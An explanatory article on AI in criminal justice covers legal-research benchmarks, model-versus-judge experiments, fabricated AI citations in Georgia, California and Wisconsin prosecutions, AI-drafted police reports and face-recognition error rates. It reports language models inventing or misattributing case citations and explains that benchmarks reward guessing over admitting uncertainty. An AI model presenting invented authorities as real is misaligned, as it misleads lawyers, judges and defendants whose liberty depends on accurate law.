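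Human experts also leave things out when they have plenty of time. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months a year compiling the states' unemployment insurance laws. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, used the compilation as an answer key for 1,647 yes-or-no questions. Answers from STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, matched the key 83 per cent of the time. The researchers checked the mismatches and found that the attorneys had missed provisions, including self-employment programmes or the authority for them in five states. With the key corrected, STARA's accuracy rose to 92 per cent.

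Two commercial products did much worse than STARA in the same test. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58 per cent of the time and Lexis's 64 per cent. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50 per cent. But Afane and colleagues corrected the answer key only for STARA's answers, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two.

The closest test to Dolan's case comes from a public defender's office in New Jersey. Experienced lawyers there put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google program that answers from documents the user supplies. According to *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), 66 per cent of the answers had problems, such as failing to address the finer points of a legal context. The program had only a small set of briefs to work from, and a "problem" could be minor, so the figure is weak evidence of how a current model with a full legal database would perform.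 Still, the result suggests that an office should try a product on its own questions before buying it.

### A war-crimes appeal and a car crash

Legal research tests require a model to find the relevant law. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, tested how language models decide cases when the law is provided. They gave the models the same cases that other scholars had used in two experiments on US federal judges.

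The first case was an appeal against a war-crimes conviction, based on the real prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, who had been chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff. The question was whether a commander who supports an army that commits atrocities is guilty only if he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. The original researchers, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, varied the precedent and the defendant. The judges received an earlier decision that supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His attitude was not supposed to affect the legal question.

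In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran each of the four versions 25 times on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The precedent clearly affected the model's decisions, and the defendant's character did not. The 31 judges were more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent made no reliable difference to their decisions. The results differed most when the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, while most of the judges overturned it. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three of them also gave a decision that contradicted their own reasons, which GPT-4o never did.

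However, GPT-4o did not consistently follow precedent. It upheld the conviction in 98 per cent of runs when the precedent supported that result, but the figures imply that it still did so in about three-quarters of runs when the precedent supported overturning it. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding, perhaps because appeal courts usually uphold the decisions they review. For someone appealing against a conviction, such a bias would be at least as worrying as a lack of sympathy.

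GPT-4o read only summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the full texts were too long for it. The summaries may have left out some details that made a defendant likeable. When Posner and Saran gave full documents to newer models, half of the runs showed some effect of sympathy, one of them in the opposite direction from the judges. Most of the newer models still responded strongly to precedent.

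The second experiment was much closer to a judge's ordinary work. A woman is severely injured in a car that her friend is driving, and her damages for pain and similar losses come to $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The accident happens in one of those states, both people live in the other, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court must use the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Daniel Klerman and Spamann, who designed the experiment, took that to be the state where both people lived.

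In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran eight versions of this case 25 times each on GPT-5, which chose the correct law all 200 times. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Sympathy made no significant difference to GPT-5 or the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score, and GPT-4o scored 90 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it always picked the state where both people lived, which was correct in South Dakota but wrong in Wyoming.

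Posner and Saran found no invented authorities in either experiment, probably in part because the models were given the relevant documents. In earlier tests of legal questions, Matthew Dahl and colleagues reported in 2024 that general-purpose models gave false information in 58 to 88 per cent of their answers. In 2025 Varun Magesh and colleagues reported false information in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from commercial legal research tools. People still quote both ranges, but the models tested are several generations old, so the ranges should not be taken as current error rates. The newer benchmark's figure of 4.3 per cent for bad sources covers only answers that were otherwise complete, so it does not provide a single figure to replace them.

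### Why a perfect score may not mean a better judge

Posner and Saran do not conclude that the models would make better judges. One reason is that GPT-4o's decisions in the war-crimes appeal were much more like those of 91 law students who had also decided it than like the judges'. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

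Law students might follow a precedent more faithfully than judges and still be worse at running a trial, assessing a witness or choosing a sentence, which the experiment did not test. The resemblance shows that people can follow a precedent on paper without a judge's experience, but not that the judges were wise to depart from it.

Posner and Saran's better argument is that some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate. Only 31 per cent of the judges in the car-crash case applied the Kansas cap, although 46 per cent should have under Klerman and Spamann's reading of the law. The judges had just read a gruesome account of the woman's injuries, and many may have thought it unjust to cut her damages by two-thirds. They avoided the cap more often under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's firm rule. Posner and Saran think the South Dakota standard may allow either answer,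 in which case some of these judges were using discretion the law gave them. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part. Other judges probably made mistakes, for example about which state the woman lived in.

Legal realists, who hold that judges respond to more than formal rules, often see this flexibility as a strength. They think bending a rule to avoid an unjust result helps keep the law acceptable to the public. Formalists reply that judges should apply the law and leave changes to the legislature. In a criminal court, flexibility can also hurt the defendant. The judges in the war-crimes experiment were harder on the man who mocked the tribunal, although the legal question was the same. If Dolan had a good legal argument but was likely to annoy a judge, he might prefer GPT-5's rigidity.

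Posner and Saran also doubt that developers could easily build a model that decides as experienced judges do. Models learn from published opinions, in which judges present their decisions as the result of legal rules and leave out other influences. When they told GPT-4o that real judges often consider sympathy, its decisions still showed no sympathy effect. They also asked it to take a realist approach in the version where it had always upheld the conviction, and it still upheld the conviction but added some policy arguments. A model that did copy judges' real behaviour would create a different problem, because it would have to give formal reasons for decisions it had reached on other grounds.

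Both experiments cover only a narrow part of judging. Each asked one legal question, with settled facts and all the documents supplied, so nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying or how long a prison sentence should be. Running GPT-5 200 times is more like asking one judge the same questions repeatedly than like asking 200 judges. The results show that a good model can apply a stated rule to a long file very consistently, even when the facts might tempt a person to do otherwise. This could help check whether a draft ruling follows the relevant precedent.

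The gap between GPT-5's perfect score and the research scores suggests that models do much better once a person has defined the question and collected the law, although the tests used different models and marking. Lou and Shin point out that trained lawyers have already put benchmark questions in order, and this is even more true of a complete set of briefs.

### Lawyers with and without AI

Few people in criminal justice propose to let a model work alone, so the more practical question is how well lawyers and judges work with one. Several randomised trials have tested this, mostly with law students. In one, students completed six realistic assignments, sometimes with an AI tool and sometimes without. Michigan Law (2025) reported that they produced better work with AI on four of the six. Time savings ranged from 12 to 37 per cent, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates,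 and evidence* (2025). Of the two tools the students used, Vincent AI, a legal research product, mainly made them faster, while OpenAI's o1-preview did more to improve the depth and clarity of their analysis.

A University of Minnesota trial, posted in April 2026, looked at whether and when people should use AI for legal work. About 100 students compiled legal materials, applied them to a client's problem and then revised a memo. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other only for the final revision, as Midwest Frontier AI explains. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that AI improved students' work on the first task by 50 to 70 per cent. The students who had used it also did better on the next task, which everyone completed without AI. This is some evidence against the view that AI weakens junior lawyers' judgement, although a single exercise cannot show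 the effects of relying on AI for years.

In the final revision, students with weak drafts often improved them with AI, while some with strong drafts made theirs worse. Part of this pattern may be statistical, since people who do unusually well on one attempt tend to do less well on the next, with or without AI. But a model's changes may also make a careful argument more ordinary. An experienced defence lawyer might therefore gain more from asking AI to gather material at the start than from letting it rewrite her finished motion.

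The strongest results come from the narrower task of reviewing requests for default judgments. A court can give a creditor a default judgment when someone sued over a debt does not respond, but it must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case to do this. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

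Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the passages in the file that support its recommendation. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster than those who did not. The gains were largest when students had to search many documents. Court staff have less time than the students did, so they could benefit more, but they might also check the recommendations less carefully. The task suits AI unusually well because the requirements are fixed in advance and all the evidence is in the file. Much criminal work is different, though some tasks are similar, such as checking that a charging document covers every element of the offence.

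In the largest trial, described in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges in working courts into three groups. One group received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. JudgeGPT combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 130,000 Pakistani opinions and statutes. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that the tool and suitable training together raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3 per cent, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments.

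That is a modest gain for each judge, but it could matter a lot in Pakistan, where 2.26 million cases were waiting at the end of 2024. Relative to population, the EU has more than ten times as many judges as Pakistan. A newer model might help more than GPT-4 did, but The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* notes that these judges have no support staff, so courts with law clerks might gain less. Resolving cases faster is also not always better in criminal law, where a judge can clear a case quickly by giving the defence too little time.

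None of these trials measured what AI does for a person accused of a crime. The student trials graded written work, and the Pakistani trial was about judges. A large public defender's office could fill much of this gap when it next buys software, by giving the first AI licences to lawyers chosen by lottery. Outside experts could then mark motions from lawyers with licences and lawyers still waiting for them, without knowing who had used AI. The office could also compare how often each group won its motions and how many hours its lawyers spent with clients.

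## Filings, court orders and police reports drafted by AI

Ray Dolan's public defender has a draft motion from a language model that cites six earlier cases. Judging by the research benchmarks, the draft has probably missed something, and it may rely on law that does not exist. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a public database of court cases in which someone has noticed false citations linked to AI. He had found more than 800 in the United States by spring 2026, according to The Sacramento Bee's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*.

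### How a model invents a case

A language model produces a fabricated citation by the same process as everything else it writes. US citations follow a fixed pattern: two names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page number and a year. Some, such as *Miranda v. Arizona*, 384 U.S. 436 (1966), appear so often in a model's training text that the model can reproduce every element. A routine decision of a state appeals court may appear only a few times or not at all.

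Suppose Dolan's lawyer asks a model without search tools for a case in which a judge excluded a line-up because it began with a face-recognition match. The model writes "State v." because the names of criminal cases often start that way. A surname comes next. Thousands are plausible and none stands out, so the model picks one. It chooses a volume, page and year in the same way. Each choice fits the ones before it, but the model never consults a list of real cases.

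In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, analysed this kind of error mathematically. They considered facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. They showed that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Citations are similar, because nobody can work out a page number from the facts of a case. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know". But most benchmarks give no credit for that answer, so developers who want high scores have a reason to reward guessing.

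An invented citation with a plausible volume and page number will usually lead to some real decision, because volumes of law reports have few blank pages. *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order* (Santina, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a California brief that cited three nonexistent cases. The volume and page numbers led to real decisions about a butter knife, an arbitration clause and uninsured motorists.

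When a model searches a legal database, the program adds passages from real opinions to the text the model is continuing. Copying a case name from those passages is much easier than recalling one, so the model fabricates fewer citations. It can still fabricate one when it cites a case from memory.

Search does less to prevent misattributed citations, because a model can find a real case and still misread it. Search software looks for passages that resemble the question. In a court opinion, the passage most like a lawyer's argument may be the judge's summary of that argument before rejecting it, or it may come from a dissent. Mary-Beth Moylan, who teaches professional responsibility at McGeorge School of Law, told The Sacramento Bee that even specialist legal products are unlikely to notice when judges emphasise or play down parts of their rulings.

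### Four checks

Dolan's lawyer has to confirm that each case exists, contains any quotation attributed to it, supports her point, and is still good law.

A person can check that a case exists by looking up both its name and its number in a legal database and making sure they lead to the same decision. This takes about a minute. Software can do it too, and a court could run such a check on every filing it receives.

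To check a quotation, she searches the opinion for the exact words. She should also check who said them, since judges quote witnesses, other judges and arguments they reject.

Checking whether a case supports the point is harder, because she has to read it. *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012) is a real US Supreme Court case, and the opinion discusses at length how judges screen unreliable eyewitness identifications. A model might well cite it in Dolan's motion to show that the judge must screen the night cleaner's identification. But Perry lost, because the Court held that the Constitution requires this screening only when the police have arranged suggestive circumstances. The motion would therefore need an argument that building a line-up around a face match was suggestive.

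A case can pass all three of these checks and still be useless because a later decision overruled it. In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the US Supreme Court held that states did not have to provide a lawyer for every poor defendant charged with a serious crime. A brief could quote *Betts* accurately on that point, but the Court overruled it in *Gideon*. Lawyers look for such problems with a citator, a service that lists later decisions and flags those that criticise or overrule the case. A flag may concern a different part of the opinion, so they may also have to read the later decision.

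If these checks take half an hour per case, six cases take three hours, or a seventh of the 21 hours she has for Dolan. With a model that searches, confirming that the cases exist is the check least likely to find a problem, though she may be tempted to stop there.

### A murder case in Georgia

In May 2019 Hannah Payne saw Kenneth Herring drive away from a minor traffic accident near Atlanta, followed him and shot him dead, as WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) recounts. She was sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder, false imprisonment and a firearm offence, and then asked the trial court for a new trial.

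Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, used AI software to draft the briefs opposing that request and did not check the citations. She also used AI to draft a proposed order for the judge to sign. Many American trial judges ask one side to draft the ruling. The US Supreme Court criticised this practice in *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, a 1985 civil case, but did not forbid it. On 12 September 2025 the judge denied Payne a new trial in an order that Leslie had largely prepared.

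Payne appealed to the Georgia Supreme Court, and in December Leslie filed a brief there that again cited cases for points they did not support. At the hearing on 18 March 2026, the justices asked whether the bad citations had been in the version of the order she gave the judge. Leslie said she did not believe so, and that somebody had revised the order. The justices pointed out that the same cases appeared in her own briefs. Two days later they ordered a written explanation, and on 27 March she admitted using AI.

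Land (2026), writing for the majority in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, reported that the justices had listed nine fabricated or misattributed citations in the trial judge's order. Leslie found twelve more in her trial-court briefs, and the justices then found at least one that she had missed, for a total of at least 22. At least eleven of these were in the order. Leslie also withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief, though some may be among those already counted.

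Leslie added twelve cases to the list, and the justices identified only one of them as nonexistent. The other eleven were apparently real but did not support her points. A program that checked only whether each case existed would have passed nearly all of them.

The court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. To return, she must complete 12 extra hours of training in ethics, brief writing and the use of AI, and then apply for reinstatement. The court also admonished both her and the district attorney's office. It vacated, or cancelled, the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one without help from either side's lawyers. Payne's conviction still stands, but the judge must decide again whether she should have a new trial.

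Justice LaGrua, joined by Justice Colvin, disagreed with part of the ruling and would not have admonished the elected district attorney, who had apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. LaGrua thought a district attorney must be able to trust her staff to do their jobs ethically. The majority replied that it had admonished the office and not the district attorney personally, because Leslie had filed the briefs on the office's behalf.

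Several people could have caught the errors earlier. Leslie should have checked the cases before she filed her briefs, and she had two more chances, when she prepared the proposed order and when she wrote her appeal brief. A supervisor could also have checked them, since the district attorney's name was on the briefs. Payne's lawyers had the strongest reason to look up the cases and could have done so when they received the briefs.

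The judge's failure to check mattered most, because signing the order turned the false citations from one side's argument into part of the court's reasons for keeping a woman in prison for life. The order formally met Chandrachud's requirement that a human being decide and sign, but nobody had checked whether the law in it was real. The Georgia Supreme Court urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, bearing in mind that AI may have helped to write them.

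Another Georgia court, in Cherokee County, has gone further. Citing Payne's case, its judges now require lawyers and people representing themselves to disclose any use of AI in a filing and certify that their citations are accurate, WSB-TV reports. Disclosure may help busy judges decide which filings to check first, but it depends on careless filers being honest about their use of AI.

### Six briefs in Nevada County

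Kyle Kjoller was in jail in Nevada County, northern California, awaiting trial. In August 2025 his lawyers filed a habeas corpus petition, which asks a court to end an unlawful detention. Madison Maxwell, a deputy district attorney in her first job after law school, filed the prosecution's answer on 4 September, having verified it under penalty of perjury. According to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*, the answer cited eight cases, three of which did not exist.

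A week earlier, a trial judge had told her office's second-in-command, Lydia Stuart, about fabricated citations in another prosecutor's brief. Santina and colleagues, who represent Kjoller, count six such briefs in four cases between August and November. One of them cited a total of 12 cases and constitutional provisions, of which only one was real and accurately cited throughout. The trial judge caught the errors in the earliest brief, and defence lawyers caught those in the other five.

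For months, the prosecutors denied that AI was responsible for most of these errors. Maxwell told the appeals court that the wrong citations "belong to real cases", but only the citation numbers did. She told Kjoller's lawyers that she had too many browser tabs open, and told a judge that she had put quotation marks around words she meant to italicise. Stuart warned the defence by email that any future motions like theirs "may warrant closer scrutiny". These details come from the defence's filing, but in February 2026 the prosecutors' office acknowledged that the Kjoller answer had "all the markings" of AI errors. Only then did it ask to withdraw the answer, 176 days after filing it.

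Corrections were slow in the other cases too. In November, Maxwell filed amended versions of two briefs, but both still contained false citations. Stuart told the trial court that her office had corrected the errors, but it did not finish correcting them until January.

Despite the false citations, the trial judge reversed course on Kjoller's detention order after a warning from the appeals court and held a new bail hearing. The appeals court then dismissed the petition as moot and refused to impose sanctions, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court orders sanctions hearing about DA's alleged AI briefing* (2026). Kjoller was eventually convicted of several firearms offences.

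In January 2026 the California Supreme Court sent the question of sanctions back to the appeals court and told it to make the prosecutors explain their conduct. Jenner & Block called the order a turning point, but the court did not decide whether anyone should be sanctioned.

Maxwell resigned in May and gave her account in a sworn declaration that August. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports her claims that Stuart urged prosecutors to use AI without any policy or training, and refused to let her report the mistakes immediately. She also said she had not known that a language model could invent cases. According to the fuller text that CalMatters published, she still cannot say which errors came from AI, her own drafting or brain fog caused by diabetes. If the office had logged its lawyers' use of AI, it could have quickly settled much of this uncertainty.

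Days later, the appeals court moved to appoint a judge to investigate. Johnson reports that the court made the appointment, while Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* says the court announced that it intended to appoint a referee. The question of sanctions was still open at that stage, although the case against Kjoller had ended.

Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit that works on pretrial detention, had joined Kjoller's public defender, and its lawyers had time to look up every citation. Most defendants do not have such help. The California Public Defenders Association argued for sanctions partly on the grounds that prosecutors' mistakes are less likely to come to light. If that is right, little can be inferred from the known cases about how many briefs with false citations judges have relied on.

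### Why the Kenosha cases collapsed

On 6 February 2026 Judge David Hughes dismissed burglary charges against two men in Kenosha County, Wisconsin. At the same hearing he sanctioned the district attorney, Xavier Solis, for a filing that contained "hallucinated and false citations". The timing alone does not show that the false citations led to the dismissal, though Hoodline's *Kenosha Judge Smacks DA After Bogus AI Citations Blow Break-In Cases* (2026) links the two in its headline.

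The evidence suggests that Hughes dismissed the cases for lack of probable cause, not because of AI. The prosecution accused the men of breaking into trailers at a trucking company in 2023, under a previous district attorney. After a preliminary hearing that year, a court sent them for trial. Their lawyers asked for dismissal in the summer of 2025, months before Solis filed the bad response, arguing that the hearing had not shown probable cause. Hughes agreed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenosha County (Wisconsin) DA Sanctioned for AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes Michael Cicchini, who represented one of the men, as saying that the judge had granted his motion "on substantive grounds". FOX6 News' *Kenosha County DA sanctioned; AI use called into question* (2026) reports that Solis also said the dismissals rested on the record of the hearing and not on AI.

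Hughes imposed a modest sanction, striking the response from the state's case. A careful response might conceivably have helped the prosecution, but the defence complained that this one did not address the main issues. The dismissals were without prejudice, so prosecutors may file the charges again.

Kenosha County already required anyone filing a document prepared with AI to name the tool, explain how they used it and describe its biases or limitations, Kenosha News reports. The county's chief prosecutor ignored this disclosure rule. The rule gave the judge an additional reason to punish him, but it did not keep the false citations out of the filing.

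### Judges who use AI themselves

AI errors can enter a case through judges as well as lawyers. In December 2025 researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that just over 60 per cent of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 per cent did so every week or every day. Legal research was the most common use among both judges and their staff. They used specialist legal products more than general ones such as ChatGPT.

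With 112 replies, the 60 per cent figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The other 390 judges did not reply, which is a bigger problem because judges who use AI and fear criticism may prefer not to answer. More than a quarter of the replies came from bankruptcy judges, who do not try criminal cases. The survey is better evidence that many federal judges have tried AI than of how often it influences criminal rulings.

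About a third of the judges allow their staff to use AI, and a fifth formally forbid it. Nearly half said court administrators had not offered them any training.

In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued a decision in a securities case for which a law school intern had used ChatGPT to do research. Neals told the Senate that this broke his ban on such use, which he had until then given to staff only verbally. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order in a dispute over a state law on diversity programmes. According to News From The States, the order named people who were not parties, misquoted state law and referred to a nonexistent case. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, and that the court had published an early draft that had not been through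 the usual review.

Both judges withdrew their rulings after litigants complained. These were civil cases, and the parties had lawyers with good reason to read every line. A defendant without a lawyer might never notice that a judge had misquoted a statute.

Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical" and refused to explain them. He later told the Senate that his staff now print every case they cite and attach it to the final draft, a simple precaution that any court could copy. This makes a fabricated citation very hard to miss and gives the judge the real text, though the judge still has to read it.

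A trial judge, Xavier Rodriguez, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI to assist with a Texas election case. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit commented on the interview in a footnote to its decision in a Texas election case, though it said it did not know whether this was the case he meant. The footnote identified no mistake but warned that the public must not think that judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools", as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) shows. Legal Tech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026) replied that the interview showed a judge using AI responsibly.

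Rodriguez also co-wrote the survey, and he had discussed his methods openly. If appeals courts criticise judges for talking about AI when nobody has found an error, other judges will probably keep quiet about it. Litigants would then find it harder to know which rulings need a closer look. Secrecy is a poor way to earn the public's confidence, though that confidence matters and Sumption's prediction about it may be right.

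### Police reports from body-camera audio

Draft One is the best-known product for drafting reports like the one on Dolan's arrest. Axon, a large American maker of body cameras, launched it in 2024. Its language model drafts the report from a transcript of the body-camera audio and leaves gaps for details missing from the recording. The officer must fill in these gaps before signing.

Draft One works from the audio, not the video. If Dolan silently held out his hands for the handcuffs, the draft will not mention it unless somebody spoke about it. The officer has to add what he saw and what he thought. His thinking matters because courts judge an arrest or a use of force partly on what the officer knew at the time.

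Speech recognition adds its own errors. Suppose Dolan said, "I hadn't been in the storeroom", and the software transcribed it as "I had been". The draft would contain an admission that he never made. The prosecutor may rely on it when choosing a charge, and the judge may rely on it when setting bail. Months later, the officer may reread the report before testifying and sincerely remember the admission.

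Absurd errors in AI-drafted police reports are less dangerous than plausible ones. Nobody would have signed a draft from Heber City, Utah, which stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI. The office mentioned an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene, an error that is easy to miss in a fluent text.

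Immigration agents have used a riskier method. *ICE agents using AI 'may explain the inaccuracy of these reports'* (Lauer, 2025) describes a federal judge's footnote about body-camera video in which an agent asks ChatGPT for help with a use-of-force report and gives it a short description and some images. A model given so little information has to fill in the rest with details typical of such reports.

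There is little independent evidence on Draft One's accuracy. Axon has reported that, in its own blind comparison, Draft One's narratives did at least as well as officers' on qualities such as completeness, neutrality and coherence. But a neutral and coherent report can still attribute the wrong words to Dolan. A better test would take a few hundred recordings, have people establish what was said and done, and count the errors in signed reports written with and without AI.

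The evidence on time savings is stronger, and less favourable than vendors' claims. In a randomised trial of 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, published in 2024, Ian Adams and colleagues found that AI assistance made no significant difference to writing time across 755 reports. Officers elsewhere say it saves them hours each week. They may be right about their own work, and newer software may be faster, but people often misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI. An officer who checks a draft properly against the recording may also save little time.

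Until recently, the defence often had no way to see what the software had written. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft once the officer had finished with it. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate because stored drafts would create disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. If the officer blames the software for a false statement in the report, Dolan's lawyer cannot easily check that claim without the draft.

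Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 524 has required police to disclose when any part of a report was written with AI and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings it drew on. The draft does not count as the officer's own statement, so the defence can't simply treat a sentence he deleted as something he once said.

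If Dolan's arrest had happened in California, his lawyer could compare the draft with the signed report. If the two were almost identical, she would have grounds to ask how carefully the officer had read the draft. But the comparison would not reveal the missing "not", because the error would be in both versions, and somebody would have to listen to the recording to find it.

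## Face matches, DNA software and other machine evidence

If Ray Dolan disputes a sentence in the police report, his lawyer can check it against the recording, but she has no similar way to check the face match that led the detective to Dolan or the DNA result from the crowbar. How far these results can be trusted depends on how often the software is wrong in similar conditions, and on how likely Dolan was to be the burglar before anyone ran it.

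### From a photograph to a list of candidates

The detective's still from the video is the probe image, the picture of the person police want to identify. A neural network turns the face in it into a template, the list of numbers that the program compares. Developers trained the network on huge collections of photographs until two pictures of the same person usually produced similar lists and pictures of different people usually did not. Few of the numbers correspond to a nameable feature, such as the width of the nose, so an examiner can't point to the feature that made two faces match.

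The program compares this template with every template in the database and gives each pair a match score. Vendors use different scales, and percentages are the most misleading. A percentage measures only how close the two templates are on the vendor's own scale. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a man whom police arrested over a "93% match", explains that 93 per cent is not the probability that two pictures show the same person.

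Someone then has to decide which scores deserve attention. If the police set a threshold, the program lists every face that scores above it, which could be none or several hundred. If they ask for a fixed number of faces, it always returns that number. Dolan's detective got twenty candidates. Only one man broke into the pharmacy, so at least nineteen of them are the wrong man, or all twenty if the burglar's photograph is not in the database.

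A human examiner usually compares the top candidates with the probe image. This is hard because the program has already picked out the faces most like the one in that image. In 2015 David White and colleagues tested people on a simulation of this task. Specialist examiners made errors about 30 per cent of the time. Passport officers who used such software at work were wrong about half the time, no better than students.

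Face matches depend on the probe image, the picture police search with. Booking photographs show a face from the front in good light, while a security camera may catch it from above, in shadow and under a cap. Police sometimes make matters worse by their choice of image. In 2017 New York detectives had a poor picture of a man stealing beer, so they searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom they thought he resembled. Clare Garvie of Georgetown University, who uncovered the case, reported that they made an arrest.

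### A hundred wrong faces

Suppose a detective searches 10 million photographs using software with a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, meaning that photographs of two different people score above the threshold once in every 100,000 comparisons. The search will produce about 100 false candidates because it makes 10 million comparisons. The same rate would be good enough to unlock a phone, which compares its user with one stored face. Florida's system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million photographs in 2022, according to the ACLU.

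Now assume a 76 per cent chance that the burglar is in the database and the program finds him. If it does, he is one of about 101 people on the list. The chance that a random candidate is the burglar is therefore 76 per cent of 1 in 101, or about 0.75 per cent.

The candidate at the top of the list is more likely to be the burglar than one taken at random, since true matches tend to score higher than false ones. With a sharp, well-lit picture, there may be a very good chance that he is. A stricter threshold would remove most of the false candidates but would also miss more burglars. When the picture is poor, nobody knows how much more likely the top candidate is to be the burglar, and the score alone isn't enough to work it out.

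Evidence unrelated to the suspect's face can change the odds quickly. Suppose two of the 100 false candidates live in the same city as the pharmacy, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the burglar does too. A random candidate from the city now has about a one in four chance of being the burglar. That is still far too low for a conviction, but enough to justify more investigation. A phone record placing the candidate near the pharmacy at 2:40 a.m. would raise his chance much further, and one placing him in another state would almost eliminate him.

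### Why the line-up does not confirm the match

The detective's next evidence against Dolan was that the night cleaner picked him out of a line-up. This is closer to a repeat of the earlier evidence than to independent confirmation, though a jury may treat it as independent.

The program chose Dolan because he looks like the man in the video, so he resembles the burglar even if he is innocent. The police then choose five other photographs of people who resemble Dolan rather than the burglar, so Dolan will probably be the closest of the six to the cleaner's memory.

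Some invented numbers show how little this adds. Suppose the cleaner would pick the real burglar 60 per cent of the time and a lookalike chosen by software 40 per cent of the time. Her choice is then only 1.5 times as likely if Dolan is guilty as if he is innocent, and it raises a 0.75 per cent chance of guilt to about 1.1 per cent. If police had found Dolan through something unrelated to his appearance, such as a tip about stolen tablets, she might pick him only 5 per cent of the time if he were innocent. Her choice would then raise the chance of guilt from 0.75 per cent to about 8 per cent.

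This lets Dolan's lawyer argue that the police made the line-up suggestive, which her motion must show under *Perry v. New Hampshire*. In a brief in a Detroit case, the ACLU (2024) argues that an identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. A prosecutor could point out that every suspect in a line-up fits the witness's description to some extent. But a description such as "thin, white, in his thirties" fits thousands of people loosely, whereas the software searches millions of faces for the closest ones. Police could make the line-up fairer by choosing fillers who also look like the man in the video.

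### What the accuracy tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face-recognition programs. In 2018 it had programs search mugshots of 12 million people. The best program failed to find the right person in 0.2 per cent of searches, compared with 4 per cent in 2014, and later programs have done better. These searches used posed photographs of people who were in the database. NIST has found far more misses with webcam pictures and side views, which are closer to what a detective usually has.

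Error rates also differ between demographic groups. In 2019 NIST reported that many face recognition programs, when comparing two photographs, falsely matched people in some groups 10 to 100 times as often as people in others. African and East Asian faces had some of the highest false match rates. In database searches, though, a few of the most accurate programs showed no detectable difference between groups.

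Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition program that police use to search the Police National Database. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that, at a low match threshold, searches wrongly produced a candidate for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of black people. For black women the figure was 9.9 per cent. Police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the disparity, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. After forces complained about losing leads, the chiefs lowered the threshold again.

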